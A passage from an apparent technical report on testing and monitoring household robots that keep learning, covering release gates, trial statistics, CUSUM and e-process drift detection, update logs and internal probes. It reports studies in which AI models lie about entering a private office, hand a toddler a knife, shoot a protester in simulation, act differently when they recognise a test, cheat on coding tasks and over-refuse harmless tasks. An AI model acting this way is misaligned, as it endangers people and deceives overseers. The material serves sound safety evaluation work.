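Recordings can also become outdated. If the owner lengthens the hallway pause from two seconds to three, the robot will still learn the old setting from every stored two-second pause. If the brakes wear, the robot will learn from its first-week recordings to brake too late. Engineers need to label each recording with the limit it illustrates, the setting at the time and the condition of the hardware, so that they can find and replace the outdated ones.

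Replay does not reliably protect constraints that nobody recorded. For example, the original robot may have kept hot pans away from table edges even though nobody listed this as a limit. Storing a random sample of ordinary behavior alongside the quotas helps protect such habits, but rare habits will be missing from the sample for the same reason as the child.

Finally, the robot may memorize the rehearsed cases without learning the rule. *DataRx* (2026) reports that a few examples from one safety dataset sharply reduced unsafe answers in language models, but that adding more examples sometimes made unsafe answers more frequent again. It suggests that the examples weren't varied enough, so the models overfitted to particular patterns of risk. A robot that has rehearsed passing the same dummy in the same hallway 100 times might slow down for that dummy but not for a toddler crawling out from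 under a table. Engineers should keep examples of some children, rooms and postures out of the buffer and use them only for testing.

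## Testing each update and re-testing on a schedule

Anchoring and replay make an update less likely to damage a constraint, but they don't show whether a particular update has damaged one. To check, engineers need a *release gate*, a set of tests that an update must pass before it reaches users or robots. The published algorithm for Learning While Deploying does not include one.

### From the training computer to the fleet

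It makes sense to run the cheapest tests first, so that most bad updates fail before anyone sets up a hallway and a dummy. The amounts below are illustrative.

| Stage | What engineers check | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests on every update | Whether the policy still proposes slow movements in recorded scenes with people | 500 recordings, a few minutes |
| Simulation | Every fixed limit, in varied rooms and light | 3,000 runs per limit, overnight |
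| A few monitored robots | Real speeds and stopping distances past a moving dummy, then ordinary chores | 10 robots for a week |
| The fleet, in portions | Emergency stops, complaints and how often safety filters step in | 1% of homes, then 10%, then all |

An update that fails at any stage goes no further. Cursor's automatic checks on each version of its coding model resemble the first row.

Simulation can show the consequences of a new policy's movements, whereas the child in a recorded scene stays on the same path whatever the policy does. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, checked how well simulation predicts a real robot's behavior. They had general-purpose AI models operate a two-armed robot and a simulated copy, and gave them five dangerous instructions, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. Six models that controlled the position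 of the grippers refused 19% of the time in simulation and in 18% of 612 physical trials. Three models that controlled the joints directly refused 31% of the time in simulation and in 41% of 252 physical trials. One of these refused in half of its physical trials with a screwdriver and a toaster because it couldn't verify that the toaster was unplugged, an objection that never came up in simulation.

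Simulation was therefore accurate enough to reject a bad update early. But these figures only measure whether a model refuses, and a simulated arm may still brake differently from a real one with worn brakes.

A week with ten monitored robots can also miss rare situations. If each robot makes 20 deliveries a day, the group makes 1,400 in the week. If a child is nearby in one delivery out of 1,000, there is about a 25% chance that none of the robots meets a child all week. This is why the test with the dummy comes first. In the last stage, engineers should choose the first homes at random and leave the others on the old version for a while. Events such as a school holiday then affect both groups, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the update.

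### When to repeat the full evaluation

A full evaluation tests every fixed limit in the register on physical robots and compares the results with the reference version. It takes too long to run after every update. Researchers who found safety failures in robots powered by popular AI models called for regular risk assessments (Lindahl, 2025). For a robot that keeps learning, engineers also have to decide what should trigger the next assessment.

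| Trigger | Example | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Every three months | Worn parts, slow changes in the home | Fast learning between dates |
| Number of updates | Every 20 updates | Fast learning | A single large update |
| Measured change | Movements differ from the reference version's by a set amount | Large shifts, whatever their cause | A small change in a rare but dangerous situation |
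| New surroundings | A house move, a new baby, a new gripper | Situations outside the last evaluation | Learning in an unchanged home |

A calendar alone is a poor way to decide when to re-test, because a model that changed every five hours would go through more than 400 versions in three months. Re-testing after a set number of updates solves this problem, but the count has to include new entries in the memory store, because the simulated customer service agent that began granting refunds too freely had no weight updates.

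Engineers can measure how much an update changed the robot's behavior by running the new version and the reference version on the same recorded scenes and comparing the movements they propose. This needs few enough resources to do after every update. They should calculate the difference separately for each limit, because averaging in ordinary chores could hide a change. A large difference is a good reason to bring an evaluation forward, but engineers shouldn't postpone one because the difference is small.

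New surroundings are a reason to re-test a robot even if it has learned nothing. Tests in a home without children don't show how it behaves around a toddler. The software can detect a new floor plan or gripper automatically, but the owner may have to report a new baby.

The safest rule is to re-test the robot as soon as any of the four triggers occurs. The robot should stop learning until the test is finished, because otherwise the results will apply to an earlier version of it.

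### When every robot has its own version

These stages assume that the company has one new version to test. If 1,000 robots learn separately in their owners' homes, there are 1,000 versions, and the company learns little about the others by testing one. The versions can also diverge quickly. According to The Robot Report, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, which runs on the robot itself, can adapt to a new two-armed body in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples.

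One solution is to put the release gate on the robot. While it charges, the robot trains a separate copy of its policy and tests that copy on a locked set of recorded scenes with the motors off. It adopts the copy only if the copy passes. The learning software must not be able to read or edit those scenes. A short physical check can follow, such as moving toward a marked target and measuring the stopping distance. If the robot learns only in a small added module, it can also send that module to the company, which can test it in simulation without receiving any recordings of the home.

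The company can also fully test a random sample of robots. If it tests 300 and none fails, it can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the fleet would fail. A fleet of 10,000 could still include 100 unsafe robots, so sampling can't replace the gate on each robot.

Before release, engineers can test the learning process itself. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model practices a task with a simulated humanoid for five episodes, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details. The benchmark measures how well models do household and industrial tasks, but engineers could use the same design to test whether a robot still follows a constraint after learning. For example, they could run 50 copies of a household robot through different simulated months, some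 with an owner who praises rushing, and then measure how safely each copy moves past a child. This would show how often learning goes wrong under those conditions, though not whether it has gone wrong in a particular home.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a robot passes a child 120 times without breaking its speed limit. If its true violation rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

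$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If none of 120 trials fails, the 95% upper bound on the robot's failure rate is about 2.5%, so a robot that breaks the limit once in every 50 trials could still produce a clean result. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 at the same confidence level takes about 3,000 clean trials, or 25 hours on one robot at 30 seconds each. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 4,700.

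For this reason, published results are often weaker than they look. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026), models controlled a simulated delivery robot that came across events unrelated to its task. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the way in 21 of 30 runs, while three other models never shot anyone. But 30 runs of one scene without a shooting only rule out shooting rates above about 10%.

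Comparing two versions takes even more trials. If their violation rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, each version needs about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Telling a 1% violation rate from a 2% rate takes about 2,300 trials per version, so a test with a few hundred trials would probably miss an update that doubled the rate.

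Engineers can run fewer trials if they record measurements as well as passes and failures. Suppose the hand's speed near a dummy averages 0.25 m/s and typically varies by 0.03 m/s between trials. About 140 trials per version are enough to detect a rise to 0.26 m/s, before many trials exceed the limit of 0.3 m/s. Engineers still need to count violations, because average speed won't reveal a rare trial in which the robot doesn't notice the dummy at all.

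Repeating one scene many times adds less information than the number of trials suggests. With *m* trials in each scene, *n* trials are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, where ρ measures how similar the results within a scene are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If engineers run 3,000 trials as 100 repeats in each of 30 scenes and ρ is 0.1, they have the equivalent of about 275. More hallways are worth more than more passes through the same hallway.

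### A knife for a toddler

The tests also have to measure what the robot does, because its answers to questions can be misleading. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, December 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows program, tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday scenarios. Each model faced the same situations as written hypotheticals and while controlling a simulated robot. In text, the models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless. With the robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings and behaved much less safely. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

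The study also found that Claude Fable 5.1 was dishonest in 62 of 100 simulations, denying that it had entered a private office although it knew or suspected that it had. A robot's own report is therefore weak evidence that it kept to a limit, and engineers should check the position log instead.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues warn that they designed the experiments to bring out failures, so the figures don't reflect how often a robot would fail in a real home. Even within the simulation, handing over a knife in 30 of 100 runs is compatible with a rate anywhere from about 22% to 40%. But difficult scenarios are useful for comparing versions, because detecting a rise from 30% to 45% takes about 160 runs per version, far fewer than the 2,300 needed to tell 1% from 2%. A release gate can include hard scenarios to check whether an update made failures more common, and realistic ones to estimate how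 often harm would occur.

Other recent experiments found a similar gap between text and action, but their results differ on which models have it. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on eleven laboratory and household tasks in which something in the scene made a harmless instruction dangerous. In one, the robot had to clear a knife off a cutting board, and the only free space was a child's toy box. Unsafe actions rose from 14% when the models answered questions about an imagined robot to 47% when they controlled a simulated arm. The whole increase came from the three models with downloadable weights. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from 2% to 80%, while the two GPT models stayed at or below 10% in every setting.

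Sun and colleagues tested seven closed models, and every one refused less once it controlled the robot. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every dangerous request in text and none on the physical robot. The two experiments used mostly different models and different tasks. Alt's models could call ready-made skills such as "pick" and "pour", while most of Sun's had to steer the grippers themselves. Any of these differences could explain why the results disagree, so a developer should test its own model with the controls the robot will use.

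Models also fail for different reasons, and the right repair depends on the reason. Sun and colleagues found that models failed most often because they misidentified an object. In Alt's experiment, the models had flagged the hazard before 73% of their unsafe actions. Better cameras might help with misidentification, but they won't help a model that recognizes bleach and still pours it into acid.

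### What the test set should contain

Alt's experiment is a good template because it includes a harmless version of each dangerous task. In the harmless version of the knife task, the robot moves a wooden spoon. Without such controls, an update that made a robot refuse everything would pass every safety test. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the safest models on the dangerous tasks, left 20% and 28% of the harmless simulator tasks unfinished. The simulator caused some of these failures, but others were unnecessary refusals or questions.

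Ten of the tasks also have a version with a safe way to finish the job, such as a clear strip of worktop for the knife. Models took the safe option in 55% of cases when they gave a single answer, but only 29% when they controlled the robot step by step.

The test should continue after the first refusal. When a model refused, Alt's simulated operator insisted up to three times without adding any information about the hazard. Models then complied in 10% of these cases in chat and 22% during step-by-step control. About three quarters of those that complied did so after the first mild reassurance. A household robot's test should therefore include an owner who responds to a refusal with mild reassurance, such as "It's fine, he's used to it."

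Engineers should test each of the household robot's fixed limits with at least a dangerous scene, a similar but harmless one, a version of the dangerous scene with a safe alternative, and a version where someone insists that the robot go ahead. They should also start some trials halfway through a task and fill the robot's memory to the size it will reach in use. They should run the simulated tests with safety filters both on and off, since a filter can hide drift.

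### ASIMOV and its successors

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV is one of the best-known series of robot safety benchmarks. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues presented its second version in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025). It tests whether a model can assess the risk and severity of injuries, stay within a particular robot's physical limits (such as how heavy a box it can lift), and detect danger as it develops in a video. Models did worse with images and video than with text, and had trouble staying within a robot's limits. Smaller models and those with less time to compute typically did worse too, which is a concern for home robots that run a small model on board.

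These tests mostly measure judgment, but ASIMOV-Agentic, which Google DeepMind introduced in July 2026 with Gemini Robotics 2, comes closer to testing action. According to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, it measures whether a supervising model can refuse unsafe commands to the policy that moves the robot, predict whether a task is possible, and ask a person for help when it is uncertain. Google DeepMind calls the new model its safest so far at following safety constraints and behaving around people, but the release included no independent test results. Eide and Holt add that ASIMOV-Agentic tests the model but doesn't settle what a specific robot may do at a specific site.

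Engineers can use the benchmarks from Alt and from Sun and colleagues to test for drift by running them on the reference version, letting the system learn, and running them again with the same settings. Neither study retested a model after a period of learning.

### When test cases leak into training

A robot that learns from its own experience can also learn from its tests. If the fleet software adds successful test runs to the shared pool, the next version may memorize the test hallway without becoming any safer around real children.

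Engineers can reduce this risk by testing a frozen copy and storing its recordings separately. They should label each recording so that software can search the training pool and memory store for test material before every evaluation. They should also reserve some cases for full evaluations. Alt, whose benchmark is public, is building held-out tasks because developers could train on the published ones or tune their models to them.

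Comparing old cases with new ones of similar difficulty can reveal a leak. If a robot breaks a limit in 1% of trials on the old cases and 6% on the new ones, about 210 trials of each kind are usually enough to detect the difference. This comparison requires a steady supply of new cases, which software can help find. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes automated systems that continuously search for a robot model's weaknesses.

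Leakage can happen even if the robot never trains on a test. An update with a true violation rate of 1% has about a 30% chance of passing 120 trials without a violation. If a team trains four such updates and releases any that pass, there is about a 76% chance that at least one gets through. The risk grows in the same way if the team keeps adjusting and retesting one update until it passes. Giving each update only one attempt at a final test on unused cases prevents much of this.

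### When the system recognizes a test

A system can also behave better during tests because it recognizes them. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which two Claude models were given a task with a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one task and one line of text, chosen because it seemed likely to show an effect, and peralice calls the result tentative.

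Anthropic's own audits suggest that models often recognize when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, the model's internal states suggested that awareness of a test had shaped a choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. The report gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model's behavior better or worse, or by how much, which anyone relying on the audit would need to know.

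So far, models seem to recognize tests less often when the tests involve robots. In Alt's experiment, the visible reasoning suggested suspicion of a test in 19% of single-answer episodes and 6% of step-by-step ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes when it suspected a test and 39% when it didn't. This doesn't prove that suspicion made it safer, because an obvious hazard could lead the model both to suspect a test and to refuse.

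The opposite mistake, treating a real situation as a test, may be more dangerous. Anthropic investigated incidents in 2026 in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, and they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A robot controlled by such a model might take risks in a real kitchen because the kitchen resembles a test.

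One remedy is to run the same scene with and without signs of a test and compare the results. Another is to make the test look like ordinary work. In early versions of Alt's benchmark, models often suspected a test when they met a hazard immediately, so each dangerous task now follows one or two harmless tasks from the same shift. In January 2026, Anthropic made the scenarios in Petri, its automated auditing tool, more realistic for the same reason.

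Logs from deployed robots are probably the best source of realistic tests. Engineers can take the log of an ordinary delivery in a consenting home, rebuild the scene in simulation and add a child who steps out from behind a door. They can also rebuild and alter near misses and occasions when a safety filter activated. Whenever they turn a log into a test, they should remove the original recording from the training pool, because otherwise the robot may have already trained on the scenario.

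## Auditing values that change gradually

A release gate that compares each update only with the previous version can pass every update while the robot gets steadily worse. Suppose a household robot breaks its speed limit near people in 1% of test trials when it leaves the factory, and ordinary learning raises the true rate by 0.1 percentage points a week. Engineers run 1,000 trials every week, and the gate blocks an update only if the rate is more than 0.5 points above the previous version's. The expected weekly rise is a fifth of that threshold, but after a year the true rate has reached 6.2%. An anchor that moves with every update allows the same gradual decline.

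Real test results are also noisy. This gate would block about 16% of the drifting robot's early updates by chance, compared with about 11% of updates to a robot that wasn't drifting. A blocked update is therefore weak evidence of drift, and a team that has seen several false alarms will probably retest the update and release it.

Engineers could instead compare each week's result with the original 1%. The expected rate passes 1.5% in week 6. But a robot whose values hadn't changed would also score above 1.5% about once every 20 weeks, because 1,000 trials are too few to measure a 1% rate precisely.

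### Adding up small excesses

A *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, combines evidence from many weeks. Each week, engineers take the violation rate *x*, subtract an allowance slightly above the reference version's rate, and add the result to a running total that never falls below zero:

$$S_w = \max(0,\; S_{w-1} + x_w - 1.25)$$

The chart raises an alarm when the total exceeds 1.5. With the expected rates from the example, it develops like this:

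| Week | Violation rate | Excess over 1.25% | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | −0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2% | −0.05 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.3% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 1.4% | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 1.5% | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 1.6% | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 1.7% | 0.45 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 1.8% | 0.55 | 1.80 |

The alarm comes in week 8, when the rate is 1.8%. In practice, noise would make it a few weeks earlier or later. Without the floor at zero, a long good period would offset a later decline and hide it.

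The allowance determines which changes the chart detects fastest. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting it halfway between the healthy level and the level engineers want to catch, so an allowance of 1.25% suits a rise from 1% to 1.5%. If the rate rose to 1.2% and stayed there, the expected total would stay at zero. Choosing the allowance therefore means deciding how much erosion to tolerate, and the allowance belongs in the register next to the limit.

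Engineers judge a chart by its *average run length*, which JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts* defines as the average number of observations before an alarm. It should be long when nothing is wrong and short when something is. By a rough calculation, this chart would give a false alarm once every several decades. Lowering the alarm line from 1.5 to 1.0 would bring the expected alarm only one week earlier and make false alarms about nine times as frequent. Even with the line at 1.5, a company with 100 such charts, for different limits and types of home, would get a false alarm about once a year.

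These figures assume that engineers know the reference version's rate. If its true rate was 1.3% but a test happened to measure 1%, the chart would eventually raise an alarm about a robot that hadn't changed. It's worth running many more trials on the reference version than on any single update.

Engineers need a gate as well as a CUSUM chart, because the chart can be slower to catch a sudden change. If the rate jumped from 1% to 2%, the expected total would take three weeks to pass 1.5, while the gate would probably block that update immediately.

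Some experimental evidence supports using CUSUM to detect gradual change. In an appendix, *GeomHerd* (2026) tested it on simulated noise with a steadily rising average. With false alarms at about 10%, CUSUM took a median of 28 steps to detect the rise, compared with 49 for a rule that checked each point separately. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) includes a simulated machine that deteriorates over 200 steps, as a stiffening joint might. The early deterioration looks almost the same as normal operation, so detectors that flag single unusual readings miss it.

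### Tests that stay valid under constant checking

Engineers who keep testing a robot for changes in its values will eventually detect one, even if its values haven't changed. If they run a fresh test every week, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, they have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured this problem in AI product monitoring, where one language model often scores another's answers. A common method repeats a standard statistical test every time a new score arrives. It raised false alarms on 75% of streams without drift in one dataset and 67% in another.

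An *e-process* solves this by treating evidence as winnings from a bet. Engineers start with an imaginary stake of 1 and bet that the violation rate is above 1%. If they bet on 2%, each violation doubles the stake, and each clean trial multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99:

$$M_t = M_{t-1} \times \begin{cases} 0.02/0.01 & \text{if trial } t \text{ is a violation} \\ 0.98/0.99 & \text{if it is clean} \end{cases}$$

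If the true rate is 1% or lower, the bet doesn't make money on average. A result called Ville's inequality then says that the chance of the stake *ever* reaching 1/α is at most α. The basic rule is to raise an alarm when

$$M_t \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

With α = 0.05, the alarm line is 20. Engineers can check the stake after every trial for as long as they like, and the total chance of a false alarm stays at or below 5%. According to *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), the trials don't have to be independent, provided a healthy robot's chance of a violation never exceeds the reference rate, whatever happened in earlier trials. This matters for robots because trials in the same hallway tend to have similar results.

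If results match their expected values, betting from week 1 raises the alarm in week 9 of the example, one week after CUSUM. But this simple version is much slower if the robot first stays healthy for a long time. After a year at 1%, the stake would be so small that the same drift would not trigger an alarm until week 26, when the robot would be breaking its limit in 3.6% of trials. Li's version adjusts each bet according to earlier results, so it should lose less while nothing is wrong. Engineers can also start new bets at intervals, as long as the bets share one false-alarm budget.

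Li compared how well an e-process and the Page–Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, detected a real and fairly subtle change of judge. The e-process detected the change in 97% of runs on one dataset and 83% on the other, compared with 8% and 40% for the Page–Hinkley test. But the judge changed all at once, so the comparison doesn't settle which method is better for slow drift.

### Update logs

Engineers can't tell from an alarm what went wrong, so they also need a record of what the robot learned and when. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a log for models that change their own weights in use. Each entry contains a *hash*, a short code computed from the current weights, the latest training data and the previous entry's hash. Altering an old entry changes every later hash, so an auditor who has kept the latest one can detect the edit. But the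 hashes don't guarantee that an entry was accurate when the company wrote it.

Nagaraj's software runs each version of the model on a fixed set of inputs and uses KL divergence to measure how much the outputs differ from the previous version's. It adds up these differences and writes a log entry whenever the total has grown by a set amount. It compares outputs because how far the weights have moved is a poor guide to behavior.

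Adding up the KL divergence of each update understates slow drift, because for small changes KL divergence grows with the square of the change. In suitable units, one update of size 1 adds ½ to the total, while 100 updates of size 0.01 in the same direction add only 0.005, although the end result is the same. Nagaraj acknowledges that the total doesn't measure distance from the validated version. Engineers should therefore also record the divergence from that version, which is ½ in both cases.

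Logs can in principle give a warning before behavior changes. In the earlier example of a robot learning to skip its hallway pause, the owner's praise had no visible effect until the 16th skip, but a log of training data would already have contained 15 praised skips. Nobody seems to have tested whether auditors would notice such a pattern among thousands of ordinary events. Counting how often people override the robot is easier, but it shows only what has already changed. This count is one of the measures in Rath's simulated drift index.

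### Reading the robot's memory

If the memory store is text, an auditor can find a bad rule before the robot next uses it. In Shao and colleagues' customer service experiment, an auditor reading the new entries might have noticed the highly rated refund before the agent started giving refunds too freely.

Reading a random sample is unlikely to work in a large store. If 10 of 20,000 entries encourage the robot to rush past people, a random sample of 300 will miss all ten about 86% of the time. It's more efficient to run test scenes for each fixed limit and read the entries the robot retrieves in those scenes.

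Reading a robot's stored memories also fails to reveal a change in its values when no single entry looks wrong. Zhao and colleagues' household agents became less safe after storing memories of harmless chores. To detect this, engineers have to run the same dangerous scenarios with the memory switched on and off and compare the robot's behavior. This comparison reveals a change only after it has happened, but does so in a test rather than in someone's home.

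An audit should also check whether the robot uses its memories correctly. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests adapting existing benchmarks of conversational memory for this purpose. For example, the account holder could lengthen the hallway pause from two seconds to three, and engineers could check a month later whether the robot still retrieves the old setting.

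### Signals inside the model

Researchers can sometimes find a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait. To get a *persona vector*, they prompt a model to show a trait, prompt it to suppress the trait, and subtract the average internal activity in one case from the average in the other. They can then measure how far a new version has moved along that direction:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{(\bar a_{\text{new}} - \bar a_{\text{ref}})\cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

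where *v* is the persona vector and *ā* is each version's average activity on the same inputs. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), persona vectors can predict the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produces.

The best evidence for an early warning comes from OpenAI. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) broke GPT-4o's internal activity into about 2.1 million features and compared them before and after training on bad advice. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

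The team then trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples. The toxic persona feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, but the models scored 0% on a misalignment test with 44 prompts. Misbehavior appeared on that test only when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored 0% on the same test but was more deceptive on other tests.

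This shows that an internal signal can be more sensitive than a behavioral test. But each mixture produced a separate model, so nobody observed the feature rise before behavior declined in the same model. Wang and colleagues also point out that they already knew which misbehavior to look for, it was easy to detect, and the training was brief. A home robot might drift for months in a way nobody anticipated.

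Other results are mixed. Elcock and colleagues found that internal changes correlate with behavior, but they compared the two in the same versions, so the correlations don't show that one comes first. *An Emergent Mirage* tracked gradients and the weights that fine-tuning had added, and found that changes in them didn't reliably coincide with changes in behavior. Gradients and added weights are cruder signals than persona features, so these results don't directly contradict the OpenAI findings.

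The monitor can also become outdated. Engineers often train a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, and leave it unchanged as the model develops. Duan (2026) tested this with two language models and four kinds of probe in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* Fine-tuning made between 43% and 54% of the probes much less accurate, depending on the training method, and about one in seven became unusable. Probes for private information degraded most, and those for refusals degraded least.

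New probes trained on the updated models recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, so the information was usually still present but in a slightly different direction. Duan ran the same unlabeled prompts through the old and new versions and calculated a correction that mapped the new activity back onto the old. The correction repaired all 111 outdated cases in a follow-up test.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Its probes for harmful requests stayed about as accurate on later versions, even when the relevant direction had turned by up to 35 degrees. However, they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, and an alarm threshold chosen on one dataset didn't work on another. The two papers used different models and updates, so a company should recheck its own probes after every round of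 learning.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares internal monitoring to checking that a car's brakes are still connected to its wheels. It argues that this monitoring could run on every batch of updates and catch damage before behavior changes, but says the tools don't exist yet. The gap is larger for robots, because all of these experiments used language models. Engineers' choice of signal also matters, because the internal signal for refusing still looked normal in Guo and colleagues' damaged models.

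### Comparing versions

Engineers can also compare a new version's behavior with the reference version's. A robot's behavior varies from run to run, so *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* recommends repeating the same scenario to find the normal range before deciding what counts as drift. If the reference version passes a dummy at 0.20 to 0.30 m/s in repeated runs, a single pass at 0.29 m/s by the new version means little, but an average of 0.29 m/s over 50 passes would be clear evidence of a change.

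Auditors can compare versions of a robot using records of its ordinary work as well as tests, which can reveal changes that nobody wrote a test for. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) analyzed about 300,000 real conversations to see how the values Claude expresses differ between models. It reduced thousands of values to four scales, one of which runs from emotional warmth to rigor. A robot maker could compare how close two versions come to people during everyday chores, as long as it allows for differences between homes.

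These comparisons detect a change in behavior after it has occurred. They give early warning only if engineers run them before the new version reaches people, or while the change is still too small to cause harm.

### When the average looks fine

Suppose 1,000 robots learn separately in their owners' homes. In 990 homes, the robot breaks its speed limit near people in 1% of trials. In the other ten, owners have praised it for rushing, and the rate has reached 20%. The fleet's average is

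$$0.99 \times 1\% + 0.01 \times 20\% = 1.19\%$$

This average is below the CUSUM chart's allowance of 1.25%, so the expected total stays at zero even though ten households have a robot that breaks its limit one time in five. If the other 990 robots improved to 0.8%, the average would fall to 0.99% and the fleet would appear safer.

*Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* (Oh and Bui, 2026) describes how this can happen in *federated learning*. Each device trains on its own private data and sends only the resulting weight changes to a central server. The server averages them and sends the result back as the starting point for the next round. If each round slightly weakens a constraint, the losses can add up. The server can't measure this, because it never sees what the individual devices do. Some systems also encrypt each device's weight changes, so the server sees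 only the average.

The privacy protections that make people willing to let a robot learn at home can also prevent the company from noticing that the robot has learned something dangerous. Oh and Bui reviewed 12 benchmarks and found none that covered both federated learning and safety. Those for federated learning mostly measured performance, and those for safety assumed direct access to the model. Oh and Bui acknowledge that their ratings involve judgment, and they ran no experiments, so the paper doesn't show how often dangerous learning goes unnoticed.

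Li's experiments show that averaging across topics can hide a decline in one of them. When answers on one topic got slightly worse, a monitor that combined all the topics never detected the change at any of the three sampling rates tested. A monitor that tracked each topic separately detected it with the same amount of checking.

Monitoring groups separately raises the risk of a false alarm, because each extra chart can trigger one. With ten groups of homes, engineers can keep the total risk at 5% by raising the e-process alarm line from 20 to 200 for each group. Detecting a 2% violation rate then takes about 1,350 trials within the affected group, instead of about 770. A single home may never produce that many relevant trials, so engineers would have to group similar homes, such as those with small children or those whose owners often praise speed.

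A group's average can still hide a bad result in one home. If each robot has its own release gate, it could send the company its score on the locked test scenes. The score reveals little about the family. The company should then look at the worst scores as well as the average, and investigate any home that stands out.

### Erosion or legitimate learning?

A robot that learns is supposed to change. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that fixed baselines may be inadequate for deployed agents that keep learning. This is a fair objection to monitoring everything a robot does, but it applies less to fixed limits. If the register limits the hand to 0.3 m/s near people, moving faster is erosion, however sensible the robot's reason. If the hallway pause has shrunk from two seconds to one, engineers can check whether the account holder approved the change.

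*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes sequential tests that respond only to harmful changes, so harmless ones don't trigger an investigation. Charting only violations of a limit, instead of every change in how the robot moves, has a similar effect. But someone still has to decide what counts as harmful, and the register won't cover every situation.

Suppose a robot used to slow down for a child behind a closed glass door and no longer does. It may have learned that the child can't reach its arm, or it may be slowing down less for all children. Auditors can't tell which from the violation rate if the register has no entry for glass doors.

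Auditors can use fixed scenarios with written reasons to tell whether a robot has refined a value or lost part of it. Before release, the safety engineer writes down what the robot should do in each scenario, why, and which fact would change the answer: "Normal speed is acceptable because the door is closed. If it is open, slow down." Every later version is then tested with the door closed and with it open. A robot that speeds up only when the door is closed has probably learned a useful distinction, while one that speeds up in both cases has lost part of its constraint. Writing the reasons in advance makes it harder to invent a justification once the robot has changed.

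If a language model plans a robot's actions, the robot can also state its reasons. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps approving 73% of credit applications but begins to do so for different reasons. A chart of approval rates would not show the change. The paper recommends monitoring the agent's written reasoning, but warns that this can't prove that its hidden reasoning is unchanged. This caution is justified for robots, since a simulated robot in Bhamidipaty and colleagues' study often denied having entered a private office.

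When the right answer is a matter of judgment, reviewers can compare versions of the robot without knowing which is which. They watch pairs of recordings of the same scene, one from the reference version and one from the current version, in random order. If the versions were equally safe, about 3.5% of sets of 100 pairs would split 61 to 39 or wider by chance. Some pairs should show the same version twice, to measure how often reviewers see a difference where none exists. The question should be about the limit being audited, such as "Which robot leaves the child more room to move?" If reviewers choose the robot they like better, they may prefer the faster one, much as ChatGPT's users liked the flattering update.

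The company's own staff may have reasons to see a faster robot as an improvement, so some judges should come from outside the company. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that auditors of a system that keeps learning need continuing access to its training data, updates and current weights. Nagaraj proposes that the company and the outside validator jointly hold the fixed set of test inputs, and concludes that logs can narrow periodic outside audits but never replace them. Joint custody lets the company train on those inputs, even by accident, so auditors should also keep some scenarios to themselves.

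Reviewers' standards can also drift. After a year of watching robots hurry past people, reviewers may accept a passing distance that would have worried them at the start. Their ratings would then stay the same while the robot became less safe.

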